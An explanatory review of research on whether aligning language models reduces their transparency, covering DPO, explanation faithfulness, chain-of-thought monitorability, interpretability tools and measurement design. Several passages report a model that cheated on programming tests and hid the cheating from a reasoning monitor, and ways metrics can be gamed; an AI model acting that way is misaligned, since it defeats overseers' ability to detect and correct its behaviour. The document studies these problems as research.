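# Does aligning language models with human values make them less transparent?

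## What do alignment and transparency mean here, and why might one cost the other?

A large language model is a program that produces text. It first learns to predict the next word in a large body of writing. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and give answers that people approve of. *Alignment* means making a model act on human values and preferences. *Transparency* is a looser term for how well people can tell what a model does and why.

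Developers want models to be both aligned and transparent, but some researchers think that more of one means less of the other. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) argues that fitting a model to observed human preferences makes it more opaque. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that models become worse at reporting what a document contains as they become more capable and more aligned. Broadly, the claim is that when a model understands meaning better and acts on human values, its reasons are harder to see.

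### Two claims in one

That sentence combines two claims. The first is that a model becomes less transparent as it gets better at understanding meaning, which is part of its *capability*, or how well it performs tasks. The second is that alignment, or training a model to act on human values, makes it less transparent regardless of any change in its understanding.

The capability claim is older and applies to far more than language models. The OECD's *What explainable AI is, why it matters and how we can achieve it*, an introductory article, describes a "performance-interpretability trade-off". People can follow a decision tree or a linear regression step by step. A deep neural network is often more accurate, but even experts cannot follow its many layers and parameters. Values play no part in this problem, which also arises in networks that only recognise images.

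Even so, the link between performance and opacity is loose. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad et al., 2020) studied eight early language models that judged whether one sentence followed from another, and measured how far human explanations of those judgements agreed with the words the models were actually sensitive to. Larger models tended to show less agreement than smaller versions of the same design, which fits the capability claim. Contrary to that claim, however, a model's accuracy did not predict its agreement with the human explanations.

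*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses an example to distinguish alignment from capability. Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. A good model should know about it, which is a matter of capability, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Avoiding that is a matter of alignment, which means selecting, from everything the model could write, what people want it to write.

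People have a reasonable basis for treating alignment and capability as one thing. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, argue that a model can recognise a threat to human values only if it understands those values, can work out what people intend and can represent the effects of actions. In 2023 and 2024 they gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot a series of short scenarios. The systems answered well when a question named dignity, but nearly always missed the value at stake when the scenario left it implicit. Those systems are long out of date, so the failures are weak evidence about current models, but the conceptual point still holds. If acting on values takes understanding, a more aligned model will often be more capable too, and either the alignment or the capability could cause a loss of transparency.

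Distinguishing alignment from capability takes an experiment that changes one and leaves the other mostly unchanged. Zahraei and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model twice, once with the usual safety examples and once without. Removing the examples cut the finished model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, but its average on capability tests only from 64.3 to 59.1. This suggests that alignment and capability are largely, but not completely, separable.

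Some definitions of alignment include transparency. Khamassi and colleagues cite a survey that lists interpretability among the four objectives of alignment, and Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, call internal transparency a basic requirement for an aligned system. Under these definitions an opaque model is not fully aligned, so no trade-off can exist. The question is empirical only under a narrower definition, where a model counts as aligned if it acts on human values, whether or not anyone can see how. The formal definition that Rodemann and colleagues propose allows this narrower sense. They describe alignment as any process that changes a model's parameters with regard to the distance between the model and some target, such as observed human behaviour or a set of written axioms. In practice, developers measure that distance on the model's answers.

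### The stages of training

A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. It can continue a false medical article as readily as a true one. *Post-training* is all later training, and it usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

The next step is *preference optimisation*. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, so developers have the fine-tuned model produce pairs of answers and ask labellers to choose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. They assume that labellers' choices reflect a hidden score for each answer, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more reliably people pick the higher-scoring answer. They then use reinforcement learning to train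 the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{q(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{q(y_l)}\right)\right)\right]$$

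Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. $p(y)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer $y$ given the prompt, and $q(y)$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the fine-tuned model. $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the data.

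Each fraction shows how much training has changed the probability of an answer. At the start the model and its reference copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's lowers the loss for that pair to about 0.63. Every update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

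For example, a prompt might ask for a one-sentence summary of a document that attributes to a large international study the false finding that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. The pair of candidate answers might be "A large international study concluded that the MMR vaccine causes autism" and "A large international study found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism." A labeller who checks the summaries against the document will pick the first, but one told to favour harmless answers may well pick the second, which then becomes $y_w$.

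The formula contains only the probabilities of the two complete answers, with no term for the labeller's reason or the computation inside the model. Any internal change that moves the two probabilities the right way lowers the loss.

It is uncertain how often real labellers reward the second kind of summary. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that preference data contain many such choices. They tested the public reward model from Tulu 3, an open family of language models, on 104 pairs of responses to health misinformation. In each pair, one response was faithful to the document and the other was not. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in exactly half of the pairs, no better than chance.

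Many recent models go through one more stage, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Because the program checks correctness rather than values, this stage is mainly capability training. Researchers often compare a finished model with its base model, but the two differ in capability as well as alignment, and a difference in transparency could come from either. *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that experts have a limited understanding of how different fine-tuning methods affect models. Researchers can learn more from families such as Tulu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR.

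### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose a finished model is given the vaccine document and writes the "no link" summary. People could try to find out what happened in four ways, each of which can fail independently of the others.

*Interpretability* is how well people can understand a model's internal computation. A researcher could look inside the network for whatever marks the vaccine claim as false, then check whether it changed the summary. The search may fail because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Sengupta and colleagues report that this problem, known as *polysemanticity*, gets worse as models grow. But it does not always prevent researchers from finding readable structure. Zahraei and colleagues fed Google's Gemma 3 27B paired versions of 82 documents, identical except that one contained a claim at odds with what the model had learned. A single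 direction in the network's activity accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how the two versions differed. A model can therefore have partly readable internals and still write a misleading summary.

A user could also ask the model why the summary mentions no link. The model might reply that it condensed the study's main finding to fit one sentence. That sounds sensible, but it is wrong if the real cause was the clash between the document and what the model had learned about vaccines. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a distinction that much later work relies on. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Their example is a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations from human-written ones. The component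 will produce convincing text, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the system reached its decision. They warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

Plausibility is easy to measure because people can rate an explanation, but faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the true reasoning and compare the two. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). One kind of test changes the input. If the same document with a true claim about vaccines gets an accurate summary, then the need to fit one sentence was probably not the cause. Matton (2025) applies this idea in *Walk the Talk?*, using a second language model to alter one concept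 in a question at a time. The method estimates how much each concept influenced the answer and compares that with what the explanation implies. On medical questions, Matton found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

The two properties need not conflict. In a small comparison, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones, and that models trained to follow instructions did well on both. The paper urges caution because of the limited sample, and GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the plausibility.

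A third check, *source faithfulness*, is whether a report matches its source, which can be tested without examining the model. The "no link" summary is right about vaccines but wrong about the document, so a reader who sees only the summary will think the document concludes the opposite of what it does. Zahraei and colleagues find that aligned models make such changes without telling the reader. Alignment doesn't require this, since one response in their tests reported the document's claim about MMR and autism and added that it contradicts established scientific evidence, which is accurate about the source and harmless to the reader. Source faithfulness is the right standard only for requests to report what a text contains, and not, for example, when a parent asks whether to vaccinate a child and needs the truth about the vaccine.

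Last, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this *chain of thought*. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from that text. For the vaccine document, the written reasoning might discuss the number of research centres and how best to shorten the text, without mentioning whether the claim is true. An observer would then have no warning that the summary would change the claim. If the reasoning said that the claim is false and the summary should correct it, the observer could predict the change, even though the summary would be just as wrong about the document. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can leave out most of the computation behind an answer and still tell an observer enough to predict the behaviour they are concerned about.

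Authors define these terms differently. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, uses "transparency" for looking inside a model and "explainability" for after-the-fact accounts of its outputs. Sengupta and colleagues use "transparency" to mean access to a model's architecture, training data or parameters. A company's openness about its data and methods is a separate matter from whether training makes a model harder to understand. For example, the makers of Tulu 3 publish their data and training code, but researchers still have to work out how the resulting network operates.

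### Three reasons to expect a trade-off

The most intuitive reason alignment might reduce transparency is that people reward explanations that sound good. A labeller can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but not whether it matches the model's computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the push for explanations that please users may make them less faithful. A possible example comes from *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which ChatGPT scored the importance of words in film reviews and gave coarse values of the sort a person would choose. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had learned to imitate human explanations rather than report on itself. The study did not compare ChatGPT with an unaligned version, so the role of RLHF in this is a conjecture.

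Another reason is that most of the preferences that shape a model are never written down. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that developers now convey values to models mainly through revealed preferences, meaning what people pick when given options. With the vaccine summaries, the data record which one the labeller picked but may not record why. RLHF stores what is learned from these choices in a reward model that is itself a neural network, which is why Rodemann and colleagues see one opaque system training another. DPO stores it directly in the language model's own parameters. Either way, there is no list of values to check the result against.

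The remaining reason comes from engineering. Designers can make a network easier to understand by forcing it to work in separate modules, or to use only a few units at a time, but such constraints may limit what it can do. Sengupta and colleagues favour these constraints but concede that they "trade off against raw capacity", though elsewhere in the same paper they suggest that the constraints might not reduce capability at all. This argument is about capability, and it bears on alignment only if Khamassi and colleagues are right that acting on human values takes a good deal of understanding, so that a network simple enough to follow would be too weak to recognise when those values are at stake.

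## How can a trade-off between alignment and transparency be measured?

Measuring one model before and after training cannot establish a trade-off between alignment and transparency, because a trade-off would have to hold across all the models that developers could have trained. Even if the model became more aligned and less transparent, a different training method might have produced the same alignment without the loss of transparency.

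### Defining the trade-off

Suppose every model has scores for alignment ($A$), transparency ($T$) and capability ($C$), with higher being better. There is a trade-off if every available model with the same $C$ as the current model and a higher $A$ has a lower $T$. "Available" means that developers could train the model with current methods and a given budget.

It helps to write down the best transparency on offer at each level of alignment:

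$$T^*(a) = \max\{\,T(m) : C(m) = c,\ A(m) \ge a\,\}$$

Here $m$ ranges over the available models, $c$ is the fixed level of capability and $a$ is the required alignment score. Plotting this against $a$ gives the *Pareto frontier*, the line of best available combinations of alignment and transparency. More alignment means less transparency where the line slopes down, but not where it is flat.

A model below the line has a fixable loss, because some other model is at least as aligned and more transparent. The size of that loss is $L = T^*(A(m)) - T(m)$. When training takes a model from alignment $a_0$ to $a_1$, the fall in its transparency therefore has two parts:

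$$T_0 - T_1 = \big[T^*(a_0) - T^*(a_1)\big] + \big[L_1 - L_0\big]$$

The first bracket is the real trade-off, and the second is the change in fixable loss. Researchers can measure the left-hand side directly, but splitting it into these two parts is much harder, because the frontier includes models that nobody has trained yet and known models give only a lower bound on it. Finding one better model proves that a loss was fixable. Repeated failures to find one make a real trade-off more likely but don't prove it.

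The answer also depends on which tests are used for the scores. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models on a public dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. After preference optimisation, the share of morally wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 57% to about 40%. But their rate of agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8, and their accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25% on average. Alignment therefore went up if $A$ is the moral test and down if it is the stereotype test. The choice of test also matters for $T$, and each kind of transparency has its own frontier.

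Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, measured a similar frontier, with capability in place of alignment. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights (the numbers that set the strength of connections between units) to zero. They then searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and the connections between them, that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They counted circuits with fewer connections as more interpretable.

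For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but text prediction worse, which is a move along the frontier. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both scores, which moves the frontier outward. Sparse models also had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, so the ordinary model was below the frontier. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that sparse training takes substantially more computing power. The same loss may therefore be a real trade-off for a developer with a small budget but fixable for a richer one.

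### Four study designs

The easiest study to run compares different finished models, as Zahraei and colleagues did with 22 checkpoints from eight model families. Such models differ in size, architecture and data as well as in alignment, so a correlation between alignment and opacity could have many causes. These comparisons are better at refuting a trade-off than at establishing one. If one of two equally capable models is both more aligned and more transparent, then the other model's level of alignment did not require its opacity, whatever caused that opacity.

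Comparing successive checkpoints of one model keeps size and architecture constant and shows when a change happened. Li and colleagues measured their models before SFT, after SFT and after preference optimisation. Most of the increase in stereotyping came from SFT, while most of the increase in leaks of private information came from preference optimisation. Comparing only the first and last models would not have shown which stage contributed most to each increase.

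Even so, each stage combines an algorithm with a dataset, and either could be responsible. Researchers can separate their effects by training the same checkpoint on the same data with different algorithms. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* with DPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) and two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers, and PPO and DPO gave the safest, but the study did not measure transparency. Zahraei and colleagues say that their evidence cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of its preference data, and that doing so would take this kind of comparison.

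A third option is to retrain the model with part of the data removed. This gives the best evidence about causes, since the researcher chooses what changes. When Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety examples, faithfulness to safety-related documents after DPO rose by 7.5 percentage points. Their main measure, the difference in faithfulness between documents the model agrees with and documents it disagrees with, fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, because faithfulness got slightly worse on documents unrelated to safety. Capability also fell, so the experiment did not hold $C$ fixed.

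Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues tried a method that takes less and needs no retraining. It uses *influence functions*, which estimate how much each training example pushed a model towards a given result, but don't observe the effect directly as an experiment would.

Researchers can find the frontier only by training for alignment and transparency together and measuring how much of both they can achieve. None of these three designs does this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide the cheating from a monitor, a second program that reads its chain of thought. They rewarded the model for reasoning that carried more information about its final output, and penalised it if the same reasoning began to lead to different outputs.

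The monitor caught 37.4% of the model's cheating, up from 1.4%, and the model solved more problems honestly than the alternatives it was compared with. Longer reasoning alone did not explain the gain. A control model rewarded just for length wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The starting model's concealment was therefore fixable. A failed attempt would have been much weaker evidence, because a better training method might still have worked.

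### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team measures a model after SFT and again after DPO. It then repeats DPO from the same SFT checkpoint without the safety data.

| Model | Alignment | Transparency | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| After DPO, all data | 85 | 60 | 60 |
| After DPO, no safety data | 74 | 62 | 60 |

Transparency falls by 8 points in the full run and by 6 in the control run. The safety data therefore accounts for 2 of the 8 points, and the rest of the DPO stage accounts for the other 6. Without the control run, the team might have blamed safety training for the whole fall.

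Alignment accounts for more than the 2 points, however. The remaining preference data also reflects what people want, and it raised the alignment score from 70 to 74. Some of the 6 points could be due to that improvement, and some to the DPO algorithm or more training.

A 2-point difference could also easily arise by chance. If repeated runs with different random seeds vary by 2 points, the difference is not evidence of an effect. The control run also had less data, which might explain the result. To test this, the team could remove an equal number of ordinary preference pairs and see whether transparency is again 62. If the control model's capability had been 55 instead of 60, lower capability might have caused the difference.

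The team knows something about what caused the loss but not whether it was avoidable. Suppose the team rewrites the preference pairs so that labellers' choices no longer favour opaque answers, and the new model scores 85 for alignment, 67 for transparency and 60 for capability. Then at least 7 of the 8 points lost in the full run were avoidable. The remaining point may reflect a trade-off, but a better method might remove it too.

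### Explaining what changed

Scores from two checkpoints show that a model has changed, but not what changed inside it. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ordinary explanation methods are badly suited to identifying such changes because they describe one model at a time. They propose comparative explainable AI (*Δ-XAI*), which explains the difference between two versions of a model.

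The method starts with a behaviour, a way to score it and a threshold for how large a change must be to count as a shift. In a hypothetical example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 80% of emergencies. This rises to 90% after fine-tuning on medical facts, then falls to 20% after a new prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the second change is a shift. The researcher then applies one explanation method to the versions just before and just after the shift, using the same questions, and describes how the explanations differ. They might show, for example, that the later version gives more weight to the word "mild" and less to "chest pain".

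Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten things a good comparison should offer, several of which are standard experimental precautions. The two versions should be given the same prompts, and a *placebo control* should separate the effect of the intervention from general drift. In the invented example, removing ordinary preference pairs serves as this control. Explanations should also lead to causal tests of whether changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour.

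To test this approach, researchers compared a small model with a copy fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. The internal activity of the two models was similar in the early layers and diverged in the last three. Replacing the copy's activity at the third-to-last layer with the original's made the copy's answers more like the original's, which suggests that this layer helps produce the harmful advice. The result is modest because the test used 15 prompts and measured how similar the answers were, not how safe.

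The same framework can treat transparency as the behaviour. In the invented example, the fall from 68 to 60 would count as a shift under any threshold below 8 points, and the researcher would look for the internal change that caused it. But the comparison assumes that the explanation method works equally well on both versions of the model, which is doubtful if the later version is less transparent.

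### What else could produce the result

Capability is the most obvious confounder. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compared capability with monitorability across checkpoints and found a weak link whose direction varied with the model and the type of task. Researchers therefore cannot correct for capability by assuming that each point of it adds or subtracts a fixed amount of transparency. It is safer to compare checkpoints of the same size that score about equally on capability tests.

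Base models create a different problem, because many transparency tests require a model to explain itself and a base model may not understand the request. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models. It gave the base models three worked examples before each question and the tuned models none, so the prompts differed as well as the training. The paper suggests that the base models may have scored lower for faithfulness because they did not understand the task.

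One way around this is to start the comparison at the SFT checkpoint, which can already follow instructions. Another is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to existing text instead of asking it to write. Zahraei and colleagues measured which summaries in a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful ones each checkpoint assigned higher probabilities. This works even for a base model, because it was trained to assign probabilities to text.

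### When the metrics disagree

The Gemma 2 comparison also shows how much can depend on the choice of metric. It gave three faithfulness scores, on a scale with a maximum of 100, to explanations of answers to commonsense questions. For the 27-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning had these effects:

| What the metric checks | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 20 | 59 |
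| Whether the same input words influenced the answer and the explanation | 40 | 15 |
| Whether the same internal activity influenced the answer and the explanation | 34 | 37 |

Tuning made the explanations much more faithful in some rows, made them much less faithful in others, and hardly changed their faithfulness in the rest. For the 9-billion-parameter model, all three scores rose.

Part of the large gain in the first row may show only that tuned models change their answers less easily, not that their explanations are more faithful. The test counts an explanation as faithful by default when the inserted word does not change the answer, which happened in 10% to 70% of cases for the tuned models.

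Researchers can test the metrics if they know in advance which explanation is faithful. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave two copies of a model different false beliefs. For example, one copy might treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful for the other. A useful metric should score the fitting explanation higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

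None of the seven metrics in the study beat 50% on every task and model. The most reliable one, which checks whether rewording the chain of thought changes the answer, did significantly better than chance in five of eight tests. Some metrics scored close to zero, probably because they give only a yes or a no. Such metrics often rate both explanations the same, and the study counts a tie as a failure. The results may also underrate the metrics in places, because the models did not reliably adopt the false beliefs in the analogy task.

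A model's confidence can also distort a metric. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that one of its measures depended strongly on how certain the model was of its answer. If training makes a model more certain, that score can change even when the explanations are no more or less faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) found that different metrics could select different explanations as the most faithful.

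Results still differ when researchers use the same test but score it differently. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had led a model to switch to a wrong answer, and measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The rate was 74.4% using a search for set phrases, 82.6% using the same search backed by a panel of language models, and 69.7% using a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.

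The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, such as a professor's suggested answer. For these hints, the search with the panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 53.9%. The search accepted almost any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 required evidence that the hint was a reason for the answer. The choice of marking method also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under one method and seventh under the other. An 8-point difference between two studies that use different marking methods therefore means very little.

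A language model can be a suitable judge. Janiak and colleagues compared their judge with human experts on 1,920 responses, and the two agreed about safety 98.4% of the time. A judge that is equally lenient towards two checkpoints also doesn't bias a comparison between them. But preference optimisation changes a model's style, which may affect the judge's scores. If the judge scores polished explanations higher, the later checkpoint will gain points for polish. High overall agreement with people can hide this, so researchers should check the judge separately on each checkpoint's answers.

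### When training targets the metric

A metric that worked well may stop working once someone trains a model to score highly on it. The inserted-word test is easy to game, because a model that copies the whole question into every explanation will always mention the inserted word and will get a nearly perfect score without revealing anything about its reasoning.

Interpretability measures have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues found their circuits with a pruning program trained to make them small while keeping them accurate. They checked that each circuit could do its task alone and that removing it harmed the model's performance. But *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computation. The pruning program also produced an accurate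 circuit for a nonsense task, which suggests that it can build a circuit the model does not normally use.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes the same kind of failure in a popular tool for tracing a network's computation. In a toy network whose workings the researchers knew, the tool replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Its account predicted the network's behaviour correctly but was wrong about how the network produced it.

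A partial safeguard is to train on one measure and judge the result by another. Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to hide its cheating under pressure from a monitor. Later training made its reasoning more informative without using any monitor's verdicts as a reward, so the model had no direct incentive to please or evade the monitor. When the monitor then caught more cheating, this was better evidence of transparency than a higher score on the trained measure would have been.

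## Does alignment training make a model's internals harder to interpret?

Whether alignment training makes a network harder to interpret depends partly on which of its parts people study. The obvious part to study is the *neuron*, a unit that turns its inputs into a single number called its *activation*. In language models, researchers mostly study the neurons in the *MLP layers*, which alternate with the attention layers that move information between words. Each MLP neuron adds to the *residual stream*, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

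### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single concept. If every neuron were monosemantic, people could understand much of a network by labelling its neurons one at a time. But many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one concept. The most famous example, which Nick Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. An observer can't tell from a high activation which of the two the model has detected.

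The standard explanation is *superposition*. On this account, a network represents properties, called *features*, as directions in the space of activations (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). A direction is a particular mixture of neurons. To represent more features than it has neurons, a network can use directions that are almost at right angles.

Two neurons, for example, have room for only two directions at right angles, but five fit if they are spread evenly, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, its nearest neighbours then seem to be active at 31% strength, because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. The network can remove these faint signals with a threshold as long as the features rarely occur together. But the network is harder for people to interpret, because each neuron now takes part in several features.

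### Finding features and following them through training

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the features again. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. Given the activations $x$, an SAE computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature and uses those strengths to rebuild $x$:

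$$f_i = \max(0,\; u_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the pattern the SAE looks for, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \,\|d_i\|$$

which penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalises using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

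The largest of these SAEs had 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or part of a word). Some features responded to specific things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to abstractions, such as deception. Changing a feature's strength changed the model's answers to match. But about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the SAEs may have left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Templeton and colleagues also had no rigorous way to check that the features capture what the model computes.

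The Claude model in the paper had already gone through post-training, so alignment had not prevented the method from finding its features. The paper reports that the method also works on the base model, but this doesn't show which of the two is easier to interpret.

Training separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the base and aligned models does not give a clean comparison, because the two sets of features may not match. Using the base model's SAE on both avoids this problem, but it may describe the aligned model badly only because it was not trained on that model's activations.

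A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one set of features from both models together, with a separate direction for each model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, sort the features with two numbers. If $d_b$ is a feature's direction in the base model and $d_a$ is its direction in the aligned model, the first number is

$$\rho = \frac{\|d_a\|}{\|d_b\| + \|d_a\|}$$

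A value near 0 means only the base model uses the feature, a value near 1 means only the aligned model does, and a value near one half means both do. The other number is the angle between $d_a$ and $d_b$. For a shared feature, a small angle means training left it roughly intact, and a large angle means training redirected it. Sinha and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that the pressure to use few features can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. A crosscoder also measures how features change, not how readable they are, so a redirected feature may be just as easy to understand as before.

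### The dispute over monosemanticity

If monosemantic neurons are easier to read, does a model pay for them with worse performance? Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that it does, and that developers should inhibit monosemanticity. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disagreed. They traced the argument to comparisons between models of different sizes, which use a stand-in for monosemanticity based on a neuron's input weights $W$ and its bias $b$, the constant that sets its threshold:

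$$b\,\|W\| = \frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{\cos(2\pi/n) - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features that share a plane, which was five in the example above. The value falls as $n$ grows, from 0.33 for three features to −0.45 for five and −1 for six.

By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion-parameter one, which fits the view of Wang and colleagues. But the 1-billion-parameter model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Yan and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern in GPT-2 and related models, and concluded that size and monosemanticity are not clearly related.

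They then looked at single models before and after DPO. In three versions of GPT-2, the measure rose in the earlier layers and fell in the later ones. It cannot be applied to Meta's Llama models, whose neurons have no bias term, so Yan and colleagues used *feature decorrelation* instead. For the activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ that two different inputs produce, this is

$$1 - \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on three datasets and measured the activations for 1,000 texts from each. Decorrelation increased after training, though again not in the last layers.

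To find out whether raising it further would help alignment, they added a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \|ZZ^{\top} - I\|_F^2$$

Each row of $Z$ is the activation vector for one input, scaled to length 1, so $ZZ^{\top}$ is a table of the cosines between every pair of inputs. $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is the table that would result if all the inputs were uncorrelated. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables, and its weight was 0.0001. The scores below are the percentages of answers that GPT-3.5 judged to meet each dataset's criteria, first with plain DPO and then with the penalty.

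| Model | Avoiding toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Avoiding sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 44.0 → 56.0 | 45.6 → 53.3 | 11.1 → 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 30.0 → 43.0 | 69.5 → 75.8 | 68.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 56.0 → 57.0 | 78.3 → 84.2 | 13.3 → 17.8 |

The penalty helped in all nine cases, although Llama 3 gained only one point on toxicity. The toxicity scores should be interpreted with caution because the judge was told to look for a continuation of the given sentence and to mark down excessive hedging. A chat model that replied "sorry, I can't" to a toxic prompt could therefore fail, which probably explains why the Llama 2 chat model scored lower than the base model.

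It is much less clear that monosemanticity caused the gains. Decorrelation compares the activations for different inputs, whereas monosemanticity is about what each neuron responds to. For example, if one input produces the activations (1, 0) in a pair of neurons and another produces (0, 1), each neuron responds to one input and decorrelation is 1. If both vectors are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both inputs, but the cosine between the vectors is still 0 and decorrelation is still 1. Decorrelation can therefore be the same for a monosemantic pair of neurons and a thoroughly mixed one. Yan and colleagues argue mathematically that monosemantic neurons produce uncorrelated activations in a simple linear model, but for decorrelation to be a good proxy, uncorrelated activations would also have to imply monosemantic neurons.

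Decorrelation may have improved alignment for a reason other than cleaner neurons. Yan and colleagues suggest that it stops DPO from overfitting to a small set of preference pairs, which would improve the scores whether or not any neuron became easier to read. They also tried a penalty on the size of the activations, a common way to make fewer neurons active at once. If cleaner neurons improved alignment, this penalty should have helped too, but the Llama 2 chat model did worse with it than with plain DPO on all three datasets. During ordinary DPO, decorrelation rose quickly and then fell as the model overfitted, so whether DPO raises it depends on when training stops.

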